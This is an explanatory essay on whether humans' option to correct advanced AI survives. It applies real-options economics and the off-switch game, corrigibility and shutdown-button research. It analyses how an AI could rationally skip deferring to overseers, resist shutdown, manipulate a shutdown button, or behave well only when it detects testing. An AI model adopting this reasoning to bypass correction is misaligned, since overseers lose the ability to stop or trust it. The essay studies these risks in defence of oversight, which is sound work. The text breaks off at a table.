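# Whether the option to correct advanced AI survives to be exercised

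## What is the argument that human control of AI is an option worth keeping?

The option argument for human control of AI is that people should keep the power to correct advanced AI systems because nobody yet knows how those systems will turn out. If an AI proves dangerous, people can still stop it, and if it proves trustworthy, they have lost little by staying in charge for a while. *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, makes a similar point. It says that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the arrival of powerful AI right, but does need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes".

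The argument uses reasoning that economists have applied since the 1970s to estimate the value of delaying an irreversible decision. They mostly assume that whoever holds an option will still be around and able to use it later. The argument for keeping human control of AI depends on the same assumption, and it is far from obvious that the assumption will hold for advanced AI.

An option is a right to do something later without a duty to do it. A shopper who buys a washing machine with thirty days to return it is an option holder. Returning the machine is the exercise of the option, and the exercise price is whatever the shopper gives up to return it, such as a collection fee and a week of doing laundry at a neighbour's. If the shop charges more for a returnable machine than for a final sale, the difference is the price of the option, which the shopper pays even if the machine works perfectly.

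With AI, the option's holder is the person, body or society entitled to intervene. Exercising the option means halting or changing the system, and the exercise price includes the loss of its services if it is shut down. Supervision, testing and slower deployment correspond to the higher price in the shop, since people bear these burdens whether or not they ever intervene.

In finance, an option lets its owner buy or sell an asset at a preset price. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) credits Myers with coining the term "real option" in 1977. A real option is the same kind of right over a real-world project, such as building a factory or clearing a forest. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's caution that a staged decision is a real option only if it includes a credible right,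 a limit to the possible loss, and a genuine decision still to make later.

### The valley that nobody can restore

The standard example is a wild valley. A developer can build on it this year or in ten years, but once it is built on, nobody can make it wild again. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

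The reason is easiest to see in the two-period version that Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through. In the first period the planner either develops the valley or leaves it. By the second period the planner has learned what the valley is worth wild (call it *x*) and what it is worth developed (*y*). If the valley is still wild, the planner can now pick whichever is larger. A planner who expects no new information has to choose on the averages instead. The gap between the two positions is the quasi-option value:

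quasi-option value = average of max(*x*, *y*) − max(average *x*, average *y*)

This number is never negative, because picking the better outcome case by case cannot do worse on average than picking one course in advance and sticking to it. The number is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the choice.

Fisher and Hanemann calculate a quasi-option value in an example they describe as partly realistic and partly hypothetical. A mountain tract in Jalisco, Mexico, is home to a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting, and breeders might one day use it to produce a cheaper crop. On their assumptions, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the tract and $0.763 billion from preserving it. But there is some chance that the grass turns out to be worth more than the development, and a planner who has waited can then keep the tract preserved.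 The quasi-option value comes to $328 million. The planner should therefore develop the tract in the first period only if doing so brings at least that much more in immediate benefits than preserving it, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop it for any immediate advantage.

This argument allows for irreversible steps. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) was already correcting the misreading that it rules them out. The paper explains that the quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of preserving the valley can be. It quotes Arrow and Fisher's point that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

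### Two measures of the same option

Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguished quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information. Quasi-option value is a conditional value, namely what learning is worth to someone who has left the valley wild. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a different measure in a 1994 book on business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that their measure was the same as quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two coincide only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point.

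*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the clearest account of the difference between quasi-option value and Dixit-Pindyck value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, conditional on preservation. It is how much better a planner can do by waiting and learning than by waiting and learning nothing. Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of preservation, given that learning will happen. It is how much better a planner can do when free to act either now or later with better information than when the choice is now or never.

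Dixit and Pindyck's own example shows how the Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value differ. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today; next year the price will go to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, $173. Waiting a year and building whatever the price is worth only $545, so the quasi-option value is $773 less $545, or about $227 before rounding. The quasi-option value is about $55 higher because it leaves out what a year's delay costs a firm that learns nothing from it.

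The confusion persists. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis, recommends as more precise a formula that subtracts the better of "develop now" and "preserve for ever" from the value of waiting. When waiting is the best course, the result is the Dixit-Pindyck figure, labelled as quasi-option value.

The word "conditional" in Traeger's definition is the important one for human control of AI. The quasi-option value compares two planners who both still have a wild valley in the second period. It measures what they gain by knowing more, assuming the choice is still theirs. The risk that the valley burns down in the meantime, or that the planner loses the authority to decide, has to be included elsewhere in the calculation.

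### The argument applied to AI

Handover means giving an AI system final authority in a way that people cannot take back. It corresponds to building on the valley, and keeping control corresponds to leaving the valley wild.

1. People are unsure whether an advanced AI's aims are good.
2. They will learn more about this as time passes.
3. Nobody can undo a handover.
4. Control lets people act on what they learn.
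5. So control is worth some cost.

The first three premises are uncertainty, learning and irreversibility, the conditions under which quasi-option value arises. Developers accept the first about their own products. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during what the company calls a critical period because, it says, current models can make mistakes or behave in harmful ways. The second requires that the uncertainty can shrink over time, since otherwise waiting gains nothing. The third is true by definition, but it may be hard to tell whether a given step in the real world amounts to a handover. The OECD chapter notes that even a cleared forest can partly grow back. Similarly, a firm that lets an AI do its accounts becomes dependent on it but could in principle hire accountants again.

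*Metis AI* (2026) applies the same economic reasoning at a much smaller scale, to tasks in which a single action cannot be undone, such as a keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.

The fourth premise hardly needs stating in the valley example, because the land does not resist its owner, and the owner's right to build next year does not depend on what the land does this year. An advanced AI could affect both whether correction works and who is in a position to attempt it, so the premise needs its own evidence in the case of AI.

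The argument supports giving up something to keep control of AI, but how much depends on numbers that the premises do not supply. It supports keeping control only until people know whether the AI is good, and gives no reason to object to a later handover to an AI that has proved good. People may also want to stay in charge for reasons outside this argument, such as self-government.

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a 2015 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, contains an early version of the idea, though it doesn't describe control as an option. The essay contrasts two ways of building an AI that learns what a person wants. The ambitious kind learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, so it has to settle questions that people are themselves confused about, such as population ethics. The narrow kind learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now,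 such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano argued that the narrow kind might achieve more than it seems, because a person's goals plainly include "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and coming to understand better what they want. An AI that served those goals well would leave the hard questions open for people to answer later.

Christiano was not sure that anything short of the ambitious approach would solve the problem in the end, and the narrow approach still requires an AI to grasp a concept like "meaningful control" robustly. He described the ambitious AI as one that could carry on with a person's goals if the person died tomorrow, and could rebuild a civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. The case for the narrow AI, by contrast, depends on people still being around to make the decisions.

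### Correcting an AI and waiting to build one

"Keeping our options open" can mean two things in debates about AI. The option to correct is people's power to shut down, retrain, restrict or replace an AI system after it is deployed. An operator uses it when pulling a misbehaving system out of service. The option to wait is the power to put off building or deploying an advanced AI and decide later, as when a government delays a launch by a year.

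The option to wait and the option to correct are easy to confuse because the economics covers both, but they are exercised in opposite ways. The holder of an option to wait exercises it by going ahead, which uses it up. Dixit and Pindyck had this case in mind when they likened an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to acquire something at a set price. The holder of an option to correct exercises it by pulling back. That is closer to a put option, the right to get rid of something on terms fixed in advance, like returning the washing machine. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep their independence from AI suppliers, describes a similar idea called "retained option value", the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed its resources. Its examples include modifying a system, switching providers and going back to a lower-technology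 process. The review acknowledges that keeping these routes open costs money.

Which of the two options is worth more depends a good deal on how the planner learns. Arrow and Fisher assumed that the planner learns about the valley without building on it, for example from botanists who study its plants. In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann called this independent learning and contrasted it with dependent learning, where only the project itself yields the information. Their example of dependent learning is offshore oil, where somebody has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is any. They thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions but granted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

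Researchers can study an AI system in the laboratory before release, but some faults may show only in use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a firm that can deploy a technology at once, pay a limited sum for a pilot, or wait. In its model, a firm that only waits learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build artificial general intelligence, instead ties safety learning directly to the time before deployment. If safety learning does depend on that time, waiting is the safer way to learn, but if it depends on use, waiting teaches little and people have to rely on correcting a system that is already running.

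### A worked example

Suppose that handing authority to an AI now is worth +100 if its aims are good and −200 if they are bad, in arbitrary units, and that the chance of good aims is 0.8. Handover then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, which makes it look like a good idea on this simple test.

Now suppose that people keep control for a trial period, find out which case holds, and cancel the AI if it is bad, for a result of 0. The expected value is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The gain from keeping control is 40, which is the expected loss avoided, 0.2 × 200. This assumes that the trial does no damage, delays no benefits and always shows correctly which case holds, and that cancellation always works. A survival probability, the chance that correction still works when the AI is bad, will later replace the last assumption.

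Control is rarely free. Let it cost 10, whatever the trial shows. Keeping control and learning is now worth 70, so the net gain over immediate handover falls to 30. The quasi-option value does not move. People who kept control but learned nothing would also pay the 10, and would then hand over on the averages, ending with 30. The difference between 70 and 30 is still 40, because the cost sits on both sides of the comparison and drops out. It would do so at any level:

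| Cost of control | Hand over now | Keep control and learn | Keep control, learn nothing | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | −10 | 40 | 0 |

If keeping control costs 50, people do better to hand over at once, because keeping it would gain them only 40. The Dixit-Pindyck value of control therefore drops to zero, although its quasi-option value is unchanged.

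The result also depends heavily on two inputs unrelated to options, the chance that the AI is bad and the damage it would then do. Halving the chance to 0.1 also halves the gain from free control, from 40 to 20. Environmental economists have found something similar. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value mattered considerably less to the decision than getting the ordinary valuations right.

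## What does option theory assume about the holder, and does human control of AI fit?

The worked example assumed that people could cancel a bad AI whenever they chose. An investor who buys an option on a stock exchange makes a similar assumption, with good reason. Suppose the investor owns a share worth $50 and pays $3 for a put option, here the right to sell the share for $50 at any time until 18 December. If the share falls to $20, the investor can still sell it for $50. If it rises, the investor keeps the share and lets the option lapse. The investor can lose at most the $3 paid for the option.

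That protection rests on seven assumptions:

1. **The holder persists.** If the investor dies in November, the heirs can use the option.
2. **The right is enforceable.** If the seller of the option can't pay, the exchange's clearing house does.
3. **The exercise price is known and bounded.** The investor gives up one share, on terms fixed at the start.
4. **The signal to act is observable, and independent of the holder and the asset.** The share price is on a screen, and reading it doesn't change it.
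5. **The asset's value does not depend on what the holder does.** One small investor cannot make the company better or worse.
6. **The loss is limited to the stake.** Here that is $3.
7. **The expiry date is known.**

### Wait and see, or act and see

Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), asked how much of this carries over to a firm's projects. They identified two critical features of financial options: the investor can't make the asset itself more attractive, and the market gives a clear signal of the option's value that the investor's behaviour doesn't affect. They called this a "wait and see" setting. A firm developing a new technology is in an "act and see" setting, where it learns whether the technology works by working on it, and the work changes the technology. In Fisher and Hanemann's offshore oil case, drilling a well also provides information, but it doesn't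 change how much oil there is.

Adner and Levinthal worried mainly about whether firms would stop projects. Paying in instalments makes a project flexible only if the firm can stop paying when the results are bad, but in an act-and-see setting bad results never quite prove that the project can't succeed. Adner and Levinthal drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. With projects the reverse is true. A firm can prove that a technology can succeed by succeeding with it, but a failed trial shows only that this team, with this much time and money, did not succeed in this market. Someone can always propose another year or another group of customers, so firms put off stopping.

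People inside the firm also have different stakes in the decision. Senior executives with many projects are "holding the option" and can drop one without much pain. The managers of that one project are "being the option", because their careers may suffer if it ends. Staff at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognised as needing to end but whose end it kept postponing.

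A written expiry date would force a decision, but most real options have none. Adner and Levinthal note that such an option can still expire. A competitor may in effect end it at a time nobody could have specified in advance. Until then, the lack of a date can lead a firm to overvalue the option, because a longer life raises an option's calculated value.

They concluded that if a firm values a project as though it would stop promptly, when in practice it is unlikely to, the valuation will probably be misleading. They proposed that firms fix deadlines, milestones and target markets before starting, but admitted that a firm that stops on schedule may throw away useful discoveries.

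### The reply and the rejoinder

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. They thought the proposed definition far too narrow, because a firm can also expand, shrink or redirect a project instead of abandoning it. They also argued that exit rules written at the start reflect what managers knew then, although the purpose of many projects is to learn more. Their illustration is a boat going up an uncharted river in search of gold, whose captain can't set the day to turn back because nobody knows the river's course.

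McGrath and her co-authors agreed that firms often carry on with projects for too long, but they blamed management rather than the theory. They listed a dozen aids to stopping, including setting minimum targets, replacing a project's champion, announcing a spending limit in public, and having people who did not start the project evaluate it. They thought a key reason for flops such as the Iridium satellite-phone venture was that nobody had applied options reasoning to them in a disciplined way.

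Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answered that the critics had mistaken a trade-off for a problem of implementation. They distinguished an investment that gives access to a list of follow-on projects known in advance from an experiment that keeps turning up new ones, and argued that an efficient process for abandoning projects has strategic drawbacks in the second case. Twenty years later, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, wrote that challenges remained over the strategic value and appropriate use of real options.

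Both sides of the dispute over the definition accept that an organisation can have the right to stop something and still not stop it, and this matters more for human control of AI than the definition does. Both cite Reuer and Leiblein, who found in 2000 that operating internationally had not limited firms' downside risk in the way options theory predicts. That evidence is about financial risk, and people might act faster when lives are in danger.

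McGrath and her co-authors' wider notion of flexibility does fit the option to correct, since people can retrain an AI instead of shutting it down. But retraining also gives them a reason to delay shutting it down. After each incident, the developer can say that the next round of training will fix the fault, and nobody can prove otherwise. A long run of good behaviour doesn't prove that an AI's aims are good, either, so people who keep control until they know whether its aims are good may never get conclusive evidence.

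### Three cases compared

| Assumption | Stock option | Wild valley | Deployed AI under human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder persists | Yes; heirs inherit it | Usually; planning authorities tend to outlast their decisions | Usually, but a severe failure could kill or disable the people in charge |
| The right is enforceable | Yes; a clearing house stands behind it | Mostly; a later government could overrule the planner | Against companies, yes; against the system or copies held by others, only if the technical means work |
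| The exercise price is known and bounded | Yes; the contract fixes it | Roughly; engineers can estimate building costs | Hard to know, and it grows as people come to depend on the system |
| The signal is observable and independent | Yes, barring fraud | Partly observable; the valley does not react to a survey | Partly observable; much of it is the AI's own behaviour |
| The asset's value does not depend on the holder | Yes, for a small investor | Largely, while the planner leaves it alone | No; people train, restrict and redirect the system |
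| The loss is limited to the stake | Yes | Yes; the income lost by waiting | No; the AI can do harm before anyone corrects it |
| The expiry date is known | Yes | No; a fire could end the option | No, and it may pass unnoticed |

The valley doesn't meet every assumption either, and economists have analysed preservation without a known expiry date. But a fire in the valley doesn't become more likely when the planner is about to choose preservation. With AI, whatever makes correction necessary may also make it fail. Put options that a bank sold on its own shares would have the same problem, because they would be most valuable if the bank collapsed and could no longer honour them. Investors avoid this by having a third party guarantee the contract, which raises the question of who could guarantee the option to correct AI.

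People's right to correct an AI system rests on ownership of the computers it runs on, on contracts, and on law. A court can order a company to switch a system off, but the system will stop only if engineers can reach every running copy. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. When the seller of an option defaults, a clearing house can pay the investor in full, but nobody could fully compensate a society for a failed attempt to correct a dangerous AI.

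Overseers would learn that it is time to act from tests, activity logs, complaints and accidents. Much of this evidence records what the AI does while people are watching. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Meta's safety policy treats awareness of being evaluated or monitored as a capability that could contribute to a loss of control. An AI that could tell when it was being tested could behave better during tests, and its overseers would then see good results from a bad system.

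An AI can affect both the signal the holder relies on and the holder's right to act on it without meaning to. If it drafts the reports that managers read, its errors distort what they know. If it does work that nobody else can do, its owner may sign away the right to withdraw it at short notice because customers want guaranteed service. It is a separate question whether an AI would use such influence on purpose or resist correction outright.

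### When stopping is expensive and the damage has begun

The assumptions about loss and exercise price are easier to test with numbers. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm that abandons its pilot loses only what the pilot cost. This is reasonable for a software budget, but it leaves out harm to other people. McGrath and colleagues point out that even in finance, the limit on losses applies to a single option. They use the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that prided itself on its options models, to show how holdings in a complex portfolio can depend on one another in ways nobody has noticed.

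In the earlier worked example, a bad AI did 200 of damage after a handover, and people who kept control cancelled it at no cost. Now let the AI do damage *d* before anyone cancels it, and let cancelling cost *k* in lost services. If control is otherwise free and correction works, and the chance of a bad AI is still 0.2, the gain from keeping control is:

gain = 0.2 × (200 − *d* − *k*)

With *d* = 30 and *k* = 50, the gain falls from 40 to 24. It reaches zero when *d* and *k* add up to 200. If the sum is higher, people would do better to leave the bad AI running, because they would lose more by stopping it than from the harm still to come.

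So a holder may have good reason not to stop. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" in firms with sunk costs. A firm that has wasted $50 million on a project should still finish it if spending another $10 million will bring in $12 million. Dependence on an AI can work similarly. Each year that a hospital reorganises itself around a system raises *k*, so a fault that would have justified withdrawing the system in the first year may not justify it in the fifth.

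### What "able to exercise" means

A right to correct an AI is of little use to people who cannot carry out the correction. Chin and his co-authors complain that much of the writing on loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

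Chin and his co-authors define control in terms of people's goals rather than power over machines. People might keep control of their food supply without controlling every AI involved in it. They might also lose control because AI systems cause enough disruption, even if no AI gains control of anything. The option to correct is narrower, and it fits what Chin and his co-authors call being in control of a particular goal. An entity controls a goal *g* if it has available a system that would reliably achieve *g*, where a system can be any arrangement of people, machines and procedures. For the option to correct, *g* is that a particular AI is halted or changed if it turns out badly. People can therefore exercise the option only if an arrangement that would reliably do this is available when they need it.

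To have control, an entity must meet four conditions. It must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working control loop, meaning that it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and checks the result. It needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances it will meet, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must be compatible with its own. For a company running an AI system, this means a board that can change its mind, monitoring that works, a shutdown procedure fast enough for the fault, enough staff to deal with many faults at once, and managers whose bonuses don't depend on keeping the system running.

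Chin and his co-authors separate what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and they argue that only what it will do counts towards control. A heater that could warm a room in a blizzard is no help if its owner has capped its power to save fuel. They also mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

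Human oversight can have the same weakness. In another of their examples, a person has to oversee an assembly process too complex to follow. Overwhelmed, the person does nothing, and the oversight fails, as anyone could have predicted from the set-up. Adding a human supervisor to an AI system therefore doesn't by itself give people the ability to correct it.

### Four ways to lose the option

People can lose the option to correct in four ways, and protection against one of them may do nothing about the others.

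**Loss of the holder.** The person or body entitled to act no longer exists or cannot make a decision. Chin and his co-authors give the examples of a driver who dies at the wheel, a patient in a coma, and a government that cannot convene or is deadlocked. The patient may recover and the government may meet again, but by then it may be too late to stop the AI.

**Loss of the right** occurs when the holder still exists but no longer has the authority to exercise the option. This happens in a handover, and can also result from a contract or a change in the law. Chin and colleagues' definition concerns ability, so entitlement has to be added to it. A regulator might know exactly how to stop a dangerous system but have no legal power to order it stopped.

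A holder can keep the authority to exercise an option but lose the means, either because they cannot see what is happening or because they cannot do anything about it. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and gave the crew unreliable readings, which ultimately led to a complete loss of control. Holders can also lose the means gradually, as they lose skills they no longer practise.

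A holder that **loses the will** to exercise its option could act but doesn't. Before the Challenger space shuttle launched in 1986, engineers had identified the risk that its rubber seals would fail in the cold. NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to a schedule, launched anyway, and everyone on board died. The projects on death row are a milder case. An outside observer can't easily tell a loss of will from a sound judgement that the exercise price is too high.

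A law that guarantees human oversight protects the right to correct an AI system, but it does not ensure that a shutdown procedure works or that a company is willing to use it. Backup decision-makers guard against losing whoever holds that right, and engineering guards against the procedure failing. The item on McGrath and her co-authors' list most likely to keep a company willing is probably the separation of those who launch a project from those who judge it. This matters especially for AI companies, because a company that depends on a single family of models would have little left if it dropped them, whereas a conglomerate can drop one product among fifty.

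The survival probability, *s*, is the chance that the holder, the right, the means and the will are all intact when people need them. If the holder has a 0.9 chance of surviving, and each of the others has a 0.9 chance of lasting given that those before it have, then *s* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. These chances must be estimated for the case where the AI has turned out badly, so a record of smooth shutdowns of well-behaved systems is weak evidence about them.

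### Which assumptions fail

Four of the seven assumptions are false for a deployed advanced AI. The signal is not independent of the AI, the AI's value depends on what people do with it, the loss has no fixed limit, and nobody knows the expiry date. The other three hold to a degree today. Current holders will probably still exist next year, they can enforce their rights over systems on their own computers, and they can withstand the loss of a system that few people rely on. These three assumptions become less reliable as AI systems grow more capable and more widely used.

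Some of the outright failures damage the option argument more than others. People's ability to change an AI's value is partly an advantage, since they may be able to repair a faulty system instead of scrapping it. The missing expiry date makes the option harder to value, but not worthless. Unlimited loss reduces the gain from control, though control still beats handover if people can stop the AI before most of the harm is done and the losses from stopping it are smaller than the harm prevented. The dependent signal is the most serious failure, because the option argument depends on people learning whether the AI is good, and the AI itself supplies much of the evidence.

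The option argument is still right that learning more before an irreversible step has value if people can act on what they learn, but it can't be assumed that they can. Adner and Levinthal thought real options suited well-specified investments, such as an overseas factory, better than open-ended ones. By the same reasoning, the argument is strong for an AI that does one defined job on its owner's computers and that the owner could do without for a month. It is much weaker for a general-purpose system that a whole economy has come to rely on.

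## Will an advanced AI let itself be corrected?

An AI system can have a reason to keep people from switching it off even if it has no survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system will do worse at almost any task if somebody stops it halfway, so for one that can plan ahead, staying on becomes a step towards finishing.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or assists its programmers when they try to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the failure, and it preserves their ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds other systems. An AI that isn't corrigible might take away people's ability to correct it, even if they kept every legal right to do so.

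### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would have a reason of its own to accept correction. Their model has two players, a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *u* to the person. It aims at whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure whether *u* is positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three choices:

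1. It acts without asking, for a result of *u*.
2. It switches itself off, for a result of 0.
3. It defers, which means that it proposes the action and waits. The person then either allows the action, for a result of *u*, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

A person who knows *u* and never errs allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Deferring therefore yields the better of *u* and 0 in every case, whereas a robot that doesn't defer has to choose on the averages. If E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then:

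gain from deferring = E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

This is the formula for quasi-option value, with 0 as the value of leaving the valley wild. The planner gains by waiting for news about the valley, and the robot gains by waiting for the person's decision, which shows whether *u* is positive. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that if the person never errs, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. In this model nobody has to force the robot to honour the person's option, because the robot expects better results from doing so.

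Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 3 more, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Now let the person err with probability *e*, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10, which comes to 7 − 10*e*. If the person errs one time in ten, that is 6, still better than 4. At *e* = 0.3 it is 4, and the robot has no reason left to ask. A robot that is more confident to begin with reaches this point much sooner:

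| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which the incentive vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The last column is always the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. So in this example, the robot defers only to people it expects to make fewer mistakes than it would make by going ahead.

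Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar result for a robot whose beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here *r* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain (a large σ²) and less when it has a strong opinion in either direction (a large |μ|). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

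### What happens as the AI learns

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 that an action is good, then makes three observations, each twice as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. The odds that the action is good rise from 7:3 to 56:3, a probability of about 0.95. Before the observations, the robot does better by deferring to a person who errs one time in ten. Afterwards, it does better by acting on its own, which is worth 9 compared with 8.5 for deferring, even though the person is just as reliable as before.

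This complicates the option argument. The option to correct an AI gets its value from what people learn, but the AI learns too, and as it becomes less uncertain, it has less reason to honour the option. People could in principle keep up by making fewer mistakes, but if the AI learns faster than they improve, it eventually stops gaining by consulting them.

That may be no loss if the AI's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But people need the option to correct an AI mainly when its confidence is not justified. A robot that is wrongly 95 per cent sure a bad action is good goes ahead and does 10 units of damage, without giving the person a chance to stop it, which they would have done nine times in ten.

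Designers can't solve this just by keeping the AI unsure. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value for the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also noted that their model is limited because it treats the person's decision as the only source of information about *u*. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

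*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can give an AI reason to act without asking. In the paper's example, an AI assistant called Rob thinks that an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking.

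Rob would still have no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, since free information can't make its choice worse on average. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, it would listen to her and then book the hotel whatever she said. The option to correct an AI requires it to defer to people, not just learn from them.

Neth argues that even if an AI defers almost all the time, one failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. He adds that misleading answers are too common to assume that such failures would be extremely rare.

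### When the AI starts from a mistake

Soares and his co-authors had already objected in 2015 that uncertainty about goals was not enough. They imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should maximise internal satisfaction, which is the part of its goal that is wrong.

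*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) quantifies this kind of failure. In one of its games, there is a one-in-ten chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function, so that the AI assigns a high reward to a ruinous result. The error does harm in half of those cases, when the AI ignores an order to shut down and the person loses 50. These cases contribute an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and the person can never win more than 2, so they lose on average whatever orders they give.

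Carey argues that the off-switch theorem assumes the AI's starting beliefs are sound, whereas a shutdown button is meant to work when other assurances have failed. An AI that was uncertain about everything that might matter would escape this objection, but he thought that reasoning over all possible worlds and values was intractable. Neth similarly argues that the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but that once people can err, designers must instead get the AI's prior beliefs about those preferences right.

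An AI can also have good reason not to defer when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player information that the other lacks. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code is for. Each combination is equally likely. The right code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code fails on the new system, for a loss of 1, while new code crashes the old system, for a loss of 5.

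If the AI always asks, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Even though the AI completely shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational, the best plan has the AI bypass the off switch half the time.

Garber and his co-authors proved that an AI can defer less to a person who is better informed, so a designer can't count on restoring deference by telling the person more. Someone who fully trusted the AI's goals might accept the file-deletion plan. Overseers of an advanced AI would be in a harder position, because they keep the off switch in case the AI doesn't share their goals. From outside, an AI that bypasses them for their benefit may look much like one that does so for other reasons.

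### Making an AI stop whatever it believes

If an AI's beliefs about value can undermine its willingness to accept correction, designers might try to make that willingness independent of those beliefs. Soares and his co-authors studied a simple case of this, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should stop when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, build only systems that also obey the button, and otherwise do its ordinary job.

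The simplest design gives the AI its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that its job is worth 10 and that there is a 0.5 chance of a press. At a cost of 1 to its work, the AI can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The expected scores are:

| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
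|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

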